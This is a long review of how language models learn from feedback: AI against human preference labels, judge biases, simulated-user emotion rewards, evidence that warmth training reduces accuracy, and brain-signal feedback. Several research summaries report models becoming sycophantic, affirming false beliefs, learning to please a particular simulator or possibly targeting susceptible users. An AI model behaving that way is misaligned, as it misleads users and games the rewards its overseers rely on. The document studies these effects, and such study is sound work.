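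Using ratings instead of choices may also change what the policy learns. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) reported that ratings of two replies disagreed with a direct ranking of them in 60% of comparisons, for both human and AI annotators.

### Human and AI labels under similar conditions

The main experiment in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* compared AI and human labels on summarizing Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. The two dialogue tasks used Anthropic's public preference data. All the policies and reward models came from the smallest version of Google's PaLM 2, and the largest version supplied the AI labels. The baseline had only supervised training, which used summaries from Reddit for the summarization task. Across their evaluations, Lee and colleagues had three people assess each of about 2,000 sets of replies. The raters ranked the replies without ties for summarization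 and helpful dialogue, and marked each reply as harmful or harmless for harmless dialogue. The figures in brackets are estimates for replies of equal length.

| Measure | Summarization | Helpful dialogue | Harmless dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF preferred to supervised baseline | 71% (59%) | 63% (61%) | – |
| RLHF preferred to supervised baseline | 73% (61%) | 64% (61%) | – |
| RLAIF preferred to RLHF | 50% (47%) | 52% (50%) | – |
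| Harmless replies, supervised baseline | – | – | 64% (64%) |
| Harmless replies, RLHF | – | – | 76% (78%) |
| Harmless replies, RLAIF | – | – | 88% (91%) |

The differences between the two win rates over the baseline, 71% against 73% on one task and 63% against 64% on the other, were not statistically significant. Gaps of this size could easily arise by chance if the two sources were equally good. Showing that they are equally good is harder, because researchers would have to decide beforehand how large a difference would matter and then rule out anything larger. For example, if a head-to-head test produced 500 independent verdicts, split evenly between the two models, the true win rate could still plausibly be anywhere between about 46% and 54%. The results make a large advantage for human labels unlikely on these two tasks, but a small one remains possible.

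Models with similar win rates can also have different faults. When Lee and colleagues read the summaries, they noticed that the RLHF model sometimes invented plausible details and the RLAIF model sometimes wrote less fluently. But a blind check of 70 examples found no significant difference in accuracy, coverage or coherence. The result also doesn't cover every kind of preference data. On a fourth dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, neither method meaningfully improved on the baseline after the researchers corrected for length.

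RLAIF's lead on harmlessness was statistically significant. But the measure counts only whether a reply is harmful, so an assistant that always answered "I don't know" would get a perfect score. It can't show whether the safer model was also more useful.

Reward models trained on AI labels predicted human choices less accurately than those trained on human labels, at 74.2% against 79.3% for summaries and 67.8% against 76.0% for helpful dialogue. The resulting policies were nevertheless about equally popular. Agreement with human labels is evidently an imperfect guide to how useful a reward model will be in training, so a judge's agreement rate can't replace a test of the finished policy.

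### Do the gains depend on a stronger judge?

Many open-source projects used GPT-3.5 to write the demonstrations for supervised training and the stronger GPT-4 to provide preference labels. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024; not the team that studied sycophancy) suspected that reinforcement learning was mainly making up for weak demonstrations. If so, a developer with access to GPT-4 might do just as well by having it write the demonstrations.

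They tested this with about 46,000 single-turn prompts from ShareGPT, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and several base models, including Llama and Mistral. One group of models learned only by imitating answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or Claude. The RLAIF models imitated answers to 10% of the prompts, then learned through DPO from AI preference labels on the other 90%. The model that supplied those labels also did the final scoring, comparing each trained model's answers to 805 instructions with those of an older GPT-3 model. Using the same model for both should have favoured RLAIF.

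After models were trained on GPT-3.5 demonstrations, further training on AI feedback often raised their win rate by more than ten percentage points. But training models to imitate GPT-4's answers to all the prompts matched or beat this two-step training for every base model, and the results with Claude were similar. When GPT-4 supplied both the demonstrations and the preference labels, training on the labels added little or nothing.

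Sharma, Keh and colleagues illustrate a possible reason with a simulated choice among 100 replies. The teacher's replies cluster around the 80th percentile of quality and the student's around the 40th. The student can learn from preference labels which of its own replies are better, but if it almost never produces a very good one, training has little to reinforce. With imitation, it learns directly from the teacher's better replies. The base model matters too. Mistral 7B reached a win rate of 71.1% when it learned from comparisons of its own replies and 68.5% when it learned from comparisons of replies by the weaker Llama 7B. Llama stayed below 48% with either set.

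The study had no human raters, so it measures how well models did when GPT-4 or Claude judged them. Sharma, Keh and colleagues warn against extending their result to human feedback. People find it easier to compare answers than to write excellent ones, so human demonstrations may be much worse than the answers people would choose. A strong language model can write an excellent answer, often with less computation than it needs to compare two long ones.

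Lee and colleagues, however, provide some evidence that the judge doesn't have to be larger than the policy. In one experiment, they replaced the large judge of summaries with one the same size as the policy. Raters preferred the resulting summaries to those of the supervised baseline 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the large judge, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.07). After the adjustment for length, both rates were 59%.

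Weak demonstrations could still be the explanation. The baseline learned from human-written summaries on Reddit, and raters preferred the RLAIF summaries to those 79% of the time. The helpful-dialogue experiment with direct RLAIF is a better counterexample, because the judge and the starting policy were exactly the same model. Raters still preferred the trained model's replies to the starting model's 66% of the time. A model can apparently recognize better replies than it usually writes, at least on this task.

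The two studies are compatible because they answer different questions. AI feedback can improve a model without a stronger judge. But when a stronger model is available, its answers may be more useful than its labels, and the main comparison in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* did not test that alternative. Other work also tries to get usable labels without a strong judge. *Aligning Large Language Models from Self-Reference AI Feedback with one General Principle* (2024) had a 13-billion-parameter model answer the prompt itself, criticize the candidate answers by comparing them with its own, and then choose. Policies trained on its labels did significantly better on benchmarks. *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024) trains a weak judge on some labelled data and then has it label the rest.

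### Consistent labels and consistent mistakes

A judge with fixed settings gives much the same label every time it sees the same prompt, so its labels contain less random noise than those of a crowd of annotators. But its biases are just as consistent, and the reward model learns them as it would learn human annotators' biases. Collecting more labels from the same judge only makes a bias easier to learn.

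Recent measurements suggest that some judges are biased more by the length of replies than by their order. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), a benchmark for judges that handle images as well as text, found that judges varied widely in their sensitivity to the order of replies. They were even more vulnerable to verbosity, and some strongly favoured the wordier reply. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared how people and models rated the verbosity of the same replies. The models' ratings had a correlation of 0.87 with length, compared with 0.44 for people's. These ratings don't show that models prefer long replies, but they do show that models can rely on length much more heavily than people do when judging how wordy a reply is.

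Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs, is harder to measure. As *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out, a judge may choose its own answer because that answer is better. Some researchers therefore use tasks with checkable answers to distinguish justified preferences from biased ones. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) instead compares judges from different model families to see whether each favours models from its own family. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that labelling an answer as the judge's own or as another model's also biases the verdict.

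The effect on training depends on where the replies come from. In ordinary RLAIF, the same policy usually writes both replies, so a judge can't favour one because of its author. It may still favour the reply that reads more like its own writing. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) discusses earlier evidence that judges prefer text with low perplexity, meaning text they can easily predict. Such a judge would gradually pull the policy towards its own style. The same review cites several studies in which judges scored text lower in languages with little training data, which would make their labels less reliable for speakers of those languages.

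Showing each pair in both orders cancels a judge's preference for one position, but not a preference for longer replies. A panel of different judges can average out individual biases, but not shared ones. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument* reports a shared bias in which the judges' ratings of a model tended to agree with the model's description of itself, while human ratings of the same outputs did not. Length, formatting and enthusiastic wording did not explain the agreement. Researchers who checked the judges only against one another, or against what models report about themselves, could mistake this agreement for evidence that the ratings are accurate.

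### Which labels should people provide?

Simply adding AI labels to human ones may not help. Lee and colleagues trained a summarization reward model on both, and raters preferred the resulting policy to the supervised baseline 71% of the time, compared with 74% when the reward model was trained on human labels alone. The difference was not significant. In more recent studies, researchers choose which items people label.

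Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Preferences*, built a dataset of about 10,000 comparisons that each had a human and an AI label. They trained a model to predict how well a reward model would perform if trained on a given mixture of the two, then used its predictions to choose the best mixture. Reward models trained on the chosen mixtures did better than those trained on only human or only AI labels. The method also worked in simulations on three other datasets. Human labels were especially useful for prompts that raised moderate safety concerns or expressed moderately complex intentions.

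In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) look for the AI labels most likely to be wrong. GPT-4o first labels every pair, and a reward model trains on those labels. The researchers then rank the pairs by how far the reward model scores GPT-4o's choice above the rejected reply. A large gap usually means the label is right, and most errors are near the bottom of the ranking, where the reward model barely agrees with the label or contradicts it. The researchers reverse the labels at the very bottom and ask people to label the next group. They then train a new reward model on the human labels, each counted several times, and the most reliable AI labels. After several rounds, the final reward model labels the whole dataset.

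People supplied 6% of the labels for Anthropic's dialogue data (HH-RLHF) and 7% for the Reddit summaries. The reward model's accuracy rose from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6% on the dialogue data and from 78.8% to 88.0% on the summaries. Without any human corrections, repeated rounds left accuracy at around 75% on both. The team then trained policies with DPO and measured how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred their replies to those of the supervised starting model:

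| Source of labels | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with human labels on selected pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Human labels were more useful when the researchers chose the pairs carefully than when they spread the same number of labels at random. Careful selection also did slightly better than using human labels throughout, which the team attributes to filtering out noisy human judgments. On the dialogue task, labels from GPT-4o alone produced no gain over the starting model, so the findings of *RLAIF vs. RLHF* may not generalize. However, the researchers had not fine-tuned the judging prompt, and a model rather than people chose the winners.

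Strong LLM judges cope better with unfamiliar inputs than reward models do, but they cost much more to run during training, so developers can also use them selectively. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) starts from a reward model trained on human preferences and calls the judge when that model is uncertain.

In Anthropic's 2022 experiment, people judged helpfulness and a model judged harm. According to OpenTrain AI's *RLAIF vs RLHF*, a blog post by a data-labelling vendor, Anthropic's 2026 constitution update and its Claude 4 system card still describe a combination of human feedback and Constitutional AI. The post doesn't establish how many labels come from each source. For medicine, law and employment, Lee and colleagues recommend using the judgments of specially trained human experts as the gold standard, because a judge model can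 pass its biases to the policy and reinforcement learning can amplify them.

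## What can a model learn from emotion in the user's text?

A model can learn from emotional text how people comfort one another and which of its own replies tend to improve a user's mood. The evidence that moods improve comes almost entirely from simulated users, so it is much less clear that the trained models help real people.

Developers use text cues in three ways. They can train a model to imitate conversations in which one person supported another, have it detect the user's emotion and adjust its reply, or reward it when the user's mood improves over several turns. For the rejected job applicant, imitation would teach the model to respond as sympathetic people had responded to others with similar news. With detection, the model would label "I still feel awful" as sadness and reply more gently. A reward would depend on whether she sounded better by the end of the chat. Only the reward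 uses her reaction to judge whether the model's replies helped, since detection uses it only to adjust the next reply.

### Recorded conversations and detected emotions

Two datasets shaped the early work. Rashkin and colleagues released EmpatheticDialogues in 2019. Each crowd worker started from one of 32 emotion words, such as "proud" or "lonely", described a time when they had felt that way, and then talked about it with another worker who couldn't see the word. This produced about 25,000 short conversations. ESConv, which Liu and colleagues released in 2021, has only about 1,050 conversations, but they are much longer. In each one, a worker described a personal problem, and another worker trained in emotional support tried to help. Each of the supporter's messages is labeled with one of eight strategies, such as asking a question, reflecting feelings or making a suggestion.

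The emotion label in EmpatheticDialogues records the emotion a worker set out to write about, not what the worker felt during the chat. ESConv comes closer to feedback because the people seeking help rated the intensity of their emotion before and after the conversation. But a conversation has around thirty messages, so two ratings aren't enough to tell which message helped. Training a model to imitate either dataset also provides no information about how people react to the model's own responses.

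A system can respond to emotion in the user's text by running a separate classifier or, more simply, by prompting the language model to adapt its tone. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) tested prompting in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. One prompt told the model to be warm all the time, and another asked for warmth on emotional content and directness on factual content. With GPT-4o-mini, the always-warm prompt cut accuracy on trivia questions from 73.2% to 62.0%, while the selective prompt kept it at 74.6%. On counselling questions, however, the selective prompt scored 3.35 out of 5 for empathy, below both the always-warm prompt (4.34) and a plain one (3.67), apparently because the model over-applied an instruction to avoid unnecessary warmth. Llama-3.1-8B did not do this, so a tone rule that works for one model may fail for another.

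### How a simulated user supplies a reward

Reinforcement learning needs thousands of conversations in which someone responds to what the model has just written. Holding these conversations with real users would be slow and expensive, and early versions of the model might upset them. *RLVER* (Wang, Ma et al., 2025) therefore uses a language model to play the user, adapting the simulator from SAGE, a test of emotional support, into a training environment.

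Each conversation begins with a persona, a background story, a stated goal and a hidden intention. A simulated version of the job applicant might be a 29-year-old who dislikes pity and asks for help with a letter, but privately wants to hear that applying wasn't foolish. The policy sees only her messages. After each reply, the simulator describes how the reply would affect her, raises or lowers her emotion score between 0 and 100, and writes her next message to fit the new score. The conversation ends when she reaches her emotional goal, the score falls to zero, or ten turns have passed.

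The reward for the whole conversation is the final score divided by 100. Suppose the applicant starts at 40, drops to 30 after a list of CV tips, recovers when the model asks what hurt most, and finishes at 70. The reward is 0.7. Because the final score counts, the model can gain from a reply that briefly lowers her mood but helps improve it by the end, which a preference label on a single reply can't capture.

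Either PPO or group relative policy optimization (GRPO) then updates the policy. GRPO runs several conversations from the same scenario and compares each result with the group's average. If four conversations end with scores of 80, 60, 40 and 20, the mean is 50 and the standard deviation is about 22. The best conversation therefore gets an advantage of about +1.3 and the worst about −1.3. The algorithm makes the replies in the best conversation more likely and those in the worst less likely. It doesn't identify which reply made the difference, so a clumsy sentence in a successful conversation is also reinforced.

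### RLVER's results

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 500 scenarios. Its score on the SAGE benchmark, the average final emotion of the simulated users, rose from 13.3 to 79.2. At the time, GPT-4o scored 79.9 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 82.4. The share of conversations ending with an emotion score below 10 fell from 76% to 9%.

The best version used PPO and had to write private reasoning about the user's feelings before each reply. Without that step, PPO scored 61.7. GRPO depended less on this step, scoring 72.0 with it and 68.3 without it. The best model lost little on other tasks. Its score fell from 77.8 to 76.6 on a mathematics test and from 70.4 to 68.6 on following instructions, while its coding score rose slightly. In simulated small talk, which it was not trained on, it scored 62.1, up from 37.8 before training but far below GPT-4o's 80.9.

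After training, the model also praised users and explored their feelings much more often, but it still rarely gave advice. When it did, the simulated users' emotion scores tended to rise, whereas at the start of training they had tended to fall. Wang and colleagues interpret this as better timing, but the model could equally have learned what this particular simulator accepts.

The simulated user's character affects how well the model learns. A more guarded version accepted 33% of the model's support strategies, compared with 52% for the ordinary one, and showed less of its feelings and needs. Models trained with guarded users did worse than those trained with ordinary users, even when tested on guarded users. They scored 44.7 rather than 59.6 with reasoning, and 25.9 rather than 47.7 without it. A user who rarely responds well gives a weak model few successes to learn from.

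### Choosing which users to practise with

*Dual-Loop Self-Evolution via Verifiable Emotion Feedback for Multi-Turn Empathetic Dialogue* (Wei, Jiang and colleagues, August 2026) addresses this problem with two loops. The inner loop trains the policy on simulated emotion scores, much as RLVER does. The outer loop uses the same scores to choose which kinds of user the model trains with next.

The researchers varied how readily the user discloses details (three levels), how strongly the user expresses negative feelings (two levels) and how much the user trusts the model (four levels). This gives 24 kinds of behaviour, which they combined with eight kinds of support need. For each combination, software estimates the pass rate p, the share of conversations that end above a chosen emotion score, and calculates a priority:

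priority = 1 − 2|p − ½|

The priority is 1 if half the conversations pass. It falls to 0.2 if 90% pass, because the model has little left to learn there, or if only 10% pass, because the model almost never produces a reply worth reinforcing. The full method adds a bonus for combinations the model has rarely tried and reserves some practice for all of them. The simulator stays fixed, so it can't drift towards users who are easier to please.

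Wei and colleagues started every model from Qwen3-8B and gave each trained version the same number of conversations. The RLVER column shows their own version of that method, with uniform practice. The next column shows a model trained with all 24 kinds of user in equal proportions.

| Measure | Starting model | RLVER | 24 kinds of user, uniform practice | Dual loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE, final simulated emotion (0–100) | 53.9 | 72.0 | 69.4 | 79.2 |
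| ESC-Eval, support quality (0–4) | 2.39 | 2.49 | 2.43 | 2.55 |
| EIBench, emotional-intelligence score | −22.4 | −9.8 | −40.6 | −7.6 |
| Human rating of overall support (0–4) | 2.3 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 3.5 |

The gain on SAGE is fairly solid. Across three training runs, the worst dual-loop score (78.1) beat the best RLVER score (73.8). A wider range of users alone didn't help and badly hurt the EIBench score, so the benefit came from choosing among them. Outside SAGE, the automatic measures improved by less, and RLVER remained ahead in EIBench's "Defense" category. The dual loop's 79.2 is not comparable with the 79.2 in the original *RLVER* paper, because the dual loop was trained from Qwen3-8B, which started 40 points higher than the paper's Qwen2.5-7B.

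### Does the score measure comfort?

RLVER's emotion score can't be checked outside the language model that produces it, unlike the verifiable rewards used for mathematics and code. Wang and colleagues call the score verifiable because the simulator derives it through explicit reasoning from the persona, the goal and the conversation. That reasoning makes the score easier to inspect, but the score still depends on a language model's judgement of what would comfort the character. In the main experiments, DeepSeek-V3 simulated the users in both training and testing, so a policy could do well by learning what DeepSeek-V3 rates as consoling.

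Wang and colleagues report that SAGE scores correlate strongly with the Barrett–Lennard Relationship Inventory, a psychological questionnaire about supportive relationships, and with ratings of empathy in individual replies. This evidence would be weaker if a language model completed the questionnaire, because its answers could share the simulator's assumptions. Wei and colleagues went further by using other models as judges on ESC-Eval and EIBench. They also asked three people to rate conversations from 100 new scenarios without telling them which system had produced each one. The raters agreed well with one another and preferred the dual-loop model. But they were reading conversations with a simulated user, so although their ratings show that the replies look supportive to an observer, they don't show whether the replies would comfort a real user.

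Simulated text may also reveal emotion more clearly than real text. Wei and colleagues had a separate model read 120 simulated conversations and guess how the simulator had been instructed to behave. The model correctly identified the strength of negative feeling in 92.5% of conversations and the level of trust in 82.5%, but all three characteristics in only 68.3%. These figures show that the simulator follows its instructions. A real applicant has not been told to show her feelings, and may write "thanks, I'm fine" because she wants the conversation to end.

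Rewarding a model for improving a user's mood could reinforce the wrong reply, even if the mood is read accurately. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people gave higher ratings to a chatbot that made them less willing to repair a relationship. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) found a consistent link between how sycophantic and how empathetic people thought a chatbot was. If agreement feels like empathy to users, training a model to improve their mood will partly train it to agree with them.

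Agreement doesn't always raise a simulated user's score. In an example from Wei and colleagues, an illustrator whose partner belittles her work starts at 40. The RLVER-trained model endorsed her hostility towards him, and her score fell to 10. The dual-loop model recognized that she wanted someone to take her art seriously, and she finished at 98. The researchers chose the case to illustrate their method, so it doesn't show how often either outcome occurs. It does show that this simulator can penalize misplaced validation, and that a model trained on such a reward can still offer it.

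Users also differ in whether they want validation and whether they deserve it, and the policy usually can't observe either. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) describes hidden user goals as the default in empathetic reinforcement learning. It distinguishes between a model's readiness to endorse a user's conduct and its ability to tell which users are at fault. Theory predicts that training with hidden user types will optimize an average over them, so a model could become readier to endorse everyone without getting better at telling who is at fault. The paper also cites an earlier finding that models trained on user feedback can learn to target susceptible users when users' traits are visible.

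Another approach replaces the single mood score with explicit criteria. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates a new scoring guide at every turn, with changing weights for understanding the user's situation, responding to feelings and offering practical help. The model that writes the guide learns partly from human preferences. In the applicant's conversation, such a guide might give more weight to listening at first and to finishing the letter later.

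### Reward models trained on conversation ratings

Some rewards come from people who have talked with a chatbot. *Training Dialogue Systems by AI Feedback for Improving Overall Dialogue Impression* (Yoshida, Mizukami and colleagues, 2025) used 1,600 Japanese conversations between people and an older chatbot. Each conversation has human ratings from 0 to 10 on twelve measures, including trust, consistency, enjoyment and whether the person wanted to talk to the system again. The researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter model to predict these ratings from the text.

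Its predictions correlated with the human ratings at between 0.76 and 0.89 on conversations held back from training. GPT-3.5, given only a prompt, reached between 0.18 and 0.41. This is the most direct evidence here that text can reveal what someone thought of a conversation, and it suggests that a general-purpose judge may miss much of what the text contains. But the ratings concern the chatbot rather than the person's mood, and all the test conversations involved the same chatbot as the training data. The "empathetic" rating measured whether the person could empathize with the system's remarks, not whether the system had shown empathy.

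Yoshida and colleagues then used the reward model to train two Japanese language models on short emotional conversations. The conversations came from a dataset of 20,000 four-turn dialogues, a Japanese counterpart to EmpatheticDialogues written around translations of the same 32 emotion words. The researchers trained 48 versions, one for each combination of measure, language model and algorithm (PPO or DPO). DPO raised the predicted ratings by about half a point on average, while PPO barely changed them.

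The human evaluation was small, with one rater judging 100 items for each measure. Raters ranked a reply from the untrained model against replies from the PPO and DPO versions, with 1 as the best rank. DPO improved the average empathy rank from 2.19 to 1.44 for one language model and from 1.97 to 1.63 for the other. Naturalness, rated on a five-point scale, rose from 2.39 to 3.14 for one model but barely changed for the other (1.93 to 1.97). However, the DPO versions ranked worse than the untrained models on how easy the conversation was to continue.

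Each measure had only one rater, so some of these differences may reflect that person's taste. A more obvious fault was that the reward model gave high scores to dull but natural replies such as "Yes" or "I think it's good". Yoshida and colleagues think this is why PPO produced so many of them.

### Does warmth make a model less accurate?

The best-known evidence that warmth has drawbacks comes from *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models to imitate warm replies, without using a reward. The paper first appeared as a preprint in 2025, titled *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, and then in *Nature* in April 2026.

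The researchers took 3,667 ChatGPT replies from 1,617 real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite each one in a warmer style. They instructed it to keep every fact, use caring language and validate the user's feelings (the preprint reproduces the prompt). They then fine-tuned Llama-8B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on the rewritten replies. They checked the change in tone with SocioT Warmth, which estimates whether a text is more likely to follow words such as "My friend said" than "The stranger said". Human raters also found the trained models warmer.

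The tests covered trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions, all with known answers. GPT-4o graded the free-text replies, and the researchers checked its grading against human annotations. Before the training, the models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. Afterwards, they were 8.6 percentage points higher on medical questions, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. When asked whether vegetarian foods from shops commonly contain hidden meat, a warm Llama-70B replied that it was glad the user had asked, then wrongly stated that many can contain it.

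The effect depended on what the user had written. The researchers added sentences about emotions, the user's relationship with the model or the importance of the question. In some versions, they also added a mistaken belief.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| An expression of emotion | 8.9 |
| An expression of sadness | 11.9 |
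| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| A mistaken belief | 11.0 |
| A mistaken belief and an expression of emotion | 12.1 |

The abstract reports that errors increased by 10 to 30 points, so the average increase on plain questions was smaller than the headline suggests. Warm models were about 40% more likely than the originals to affirm a false belief. Poorer knowledge alone does not explain this figure, because the researchers asked each question with and without the belief, and questions that a model got wrong both times cancelled out.

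Several controls suggest that warmth caused the increase in errors. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and did about as well on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama-8B lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. Warm replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. In the most important control, the researchers trained three of the larger models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold, direct style. Changes in these models' error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. Prompting for warmth had a weaker and less consistent effect than fine-tuning.

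Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the warm and cold replies may differ in more than warmth. The instruction to validate feelings may be one such difference, because a model could easily start to validate beliefs too. They suggest that warmth and agreement often occur together in the human text models learn from, or that human raters reward warmth over accuracy when the two conflict, but their experiments don't distinguish between these explanations. They propose training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as a skilled therapist might offer.

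### A partial replication with a neutral control

Shi and colleagues argue that the damage comes mainly from fine-tuning on conversations that are very different from the test questions. They rebuilt the ShareGPT dataset at about ten times its original size and trained three models of about eight billion parameters on it. One version of the data had warm replies, and another kept ChatGPT's original replies as a control, which the earlier study lacked. Each cell shows the change in percentage points after training on the original replies, then the change after training on the warm ones.

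| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-R1 (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | −9 / −9 | −9 / −6 | −3 / −2 |
| Honesty under pressure (MASK) | −16 / −8 | +32 / +34 | −26 / −11 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | −2 / −6 | −5 / −9 | −14 / −5 |
| Medical questions (MedQA) | −2 / −3 | −3 / −4 | −10 / −9 |

Training on the original replies usually lowered accuracy about as much as training on the warm ones, and sometimes more. So for small models, a fall in accuracy after warmth training is weak evidence that warmth is harmful, unless a neutral control shows a smaller fall.

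The two studies can both be right. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their cold control on larger models, which may forget less during fine-tuning. They didn't run it on Llama-8B, their only model with a clear loss of general knowledge. Shi and colleagues also tested misconceptions and medicine with multiple-choice questions, which leave little room for a soft or evasive answer, whereas the earlier study used free text. Their sycophancy test could hardly detect an increase, because the untrained models resisted the user's view only 4–6% of the time.

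The second training experiment used 4,803 examples that resembled the test tasks. GPT-4o wrote two answers to each, one always warm and one in a tone suited to the subject. Most of the earlier damage disappeared. But models trained on the warm answers scored lower on honesty under pressure than models trained on the adaptive ones in all three cases, by 15, 29 and 7 points. The warm models did as well or better on misconceptions and medical questions. Uniform warmth therefore seems to harm some kinds of reliability even when the training data suit the tests.

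Emotional messages can also affect a model that has had no warmth training. Shi and colleagues added sad, angry, happy or desperate sentences to 1,664 test questions. The accuracy of Llama without warmth training fell from 43% to 29% on medical reasoning, partly because it sometimes referred the user to crisis services instead of answering. But emotional wording improved the scores of all six models they tried on the honesty test.

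Researchers have not settled on how to measure empathy. Shi and colleagues asked people to rate the empathy of different answers to the same question. SocioT Warmth matched their judgment of which answer was more empathetic only 31% of the time, worse than guessing, while GPT-4o and Gemini matched it nearly 80% of the time. This doesn't undo the earlier study's result, since human raters had also found its models warmer, but a warmer style evidently differs from greater empathy.

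Shi and colleagues also ran a small experiment with an empathy reward. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 3,000 emotional messages, using a judge model to score its replies for understanding, expression and attention to the user's needs. The reward gave less weight to length and general quality. The model's empathy score on counselling questions rose from 3.59 to 3.92 out of 5, but its accuracy on trivia fell from 35% to 29% and its honesty under pressure fell from 26% to 20%. This was a single run with no matching model trained on a neutral reward, so it can't separate the effect of rewarding empathy from that of further training.

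## What can brain and body signals reveal about a reader's reaction?

Brain and body signals can reveal, with better than chance accuracy, that a reader has noticed a mistake or is concentrating hard. In the experiments closest to chatbot use, they haven't revealed whether the reader agreed with the text. These signals are appealing because the reader doesn't have to report her reaction. For example, a job applicant who politely types "thanks, I'm fine" may still have reacted to a sentence that annoyed her. Researchers call a system that detects brain responses without requiring deliberate action a passive brain-computer interface.

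### What each sensor records

EEG electrodes record tiny voltage changes on the scalp produced by large groups of brain cells acting together. The equipment takes hundreds of readings a second, so it can time a response to within a few thousandths of a second. It is much worse at locating the response, because the skull blurs the signal. Blinks and jaw movements also produce voltages, often larger than those from the brain.

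fNIRS measures the blood supply instead. Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, used a headband that shines two wavelengths of near-infrared light into the prefrontal cortex, the area behind the forehead. Blood with and without oxygen absorbs the two wavelengths differently, so the returning light shows how oxygen levels are changing. The method tolerates movement better than EEG, but the signal lags by five to seven seconds. A reader gets through a sentence or more in that time, so fNIRS suits a lasting state such as concentration better than a reaction to one word.

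An eye tracker records where a person looks and for how long. In a mouse-and-gaze experiment, Chang and colleagues found that some people read chatbot answers steadily to the end, some kept going back, and some barely read them at all. When two answers appeared side by side, readers concentrated on the opening words of the right-hand one but on the top middle of the left-hand one. Gaze data helped the predictions most when answers were short, while longer answers made readers scroll. Overall, removing the mouse data hurt the predictions more than removing the gaze data.

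Peripheral measures record the body's response rather than the brain's. Skin conductance rises when sweat glands become more active, and heart rate changes with excitement, stress and physical effort. These measures can suggest that a reply affected the reader, but they usually can't show whether it pleased or angered her. Santaniello and colleagues mention skin conductance as a possible addition to future systems, but none of the experiments below used skin conductance or heart rate.

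### From a recording to an estimate

In *Towards neuroadaptive chatbots*, Gherman and Zander (2025) tried to detect whether readers had noticed a factual error. Participants read statements one word at a time, and the last word made each statement true or false, as in "A baby cat is called a puppy."

To clean the recordings, the researchers first removed faulty channels and filtered out slow drifts in voltage. They then used independent component analysis, which separates a mixed recording into sources that vary independently of one another. Software labelled each source as brain, eye, muscle or something else, and the researchers ran every analysis twice, once with all the sources and once without those from outside the brain.

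Next they took the signal from 200 to 800 milliseconds after each final word appeared and divided it into twelve 50-millisecond slices. Averaging the voltage in each slice at each of the 64 electrodes gives 12 × 64 = 768 numbers, or features, that describe the reader's response to that word.

Gherman and Zander classified these features with linear discriminant analysis, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and outputs "correct" or "incorrect" depending on which side of a threshold the total falls. They had only about 120 training examples per person, and a classifier with 768 weights can easily fit chance patterns in so few examples, so they used a regularized version that limits the weights.

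The last step is to test the classifier on data it was not trained on. Gherman and Zander held out 20% of each person's trials for this. They used the other 80% for cross-validation, training the classifier on four-fifths of the data and testing it on the remaining fifth, until each fifth had been used for testing. This gives the calibration accuracy, but the held-out trials are a better guide to how the classifier would perform in use.

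Small lapses in keeping test data separate from training data can inflate a result. Chang and colleagues picked the 50 most useful features from their whole dataset before they cross-validated the classifier, so the test data influenced its design. The reported accuracy of 64% may therefore be slightly too high.

If people press one button for "satisfied" and another for "unsatisfied", an EEG decoder may succeed by detecting the planned hand movement rather than the reaction itself. Zhang and colleagues checked for this in their experiment with generated images. They found that the frontal electrodes contributed most to the decoding and took this as evidence that the signal reflected evaluation rather than movement.

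### How the brain responds to an error

A single reaction is hard to detect in a brain recording because other brain activity obscures it. Neuroscientists therefore repeat an event many times, line up the recordings and average them. The result, called an event-related potential, keeps the activity that consistently follows the event. Random activity shrinks with the square root of the number of repeats, so 100 repeats reduce it to a tenth. A feedback system can't average this way because the reader sees each reply only once, so the decoder has to classify a single noisy response.

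An error-related potential is a brain response to perceiving a mistake, whether one's own or a machine's. It is attractive as feedback because it is involuntary. In *Neuroadaptive technology enables implicit cursor control based on medial prefrontal cortex activity*, Zander, Krol and colleagues (2016) used a closely related response to steer a cursor in real time. The 19 participants watched the cursor jump between points on a grid, knowing that one corner was the target. About 180 milliseconds after each jump, the height of a voltage peak varied with the angle between the jump and the direction of the target.

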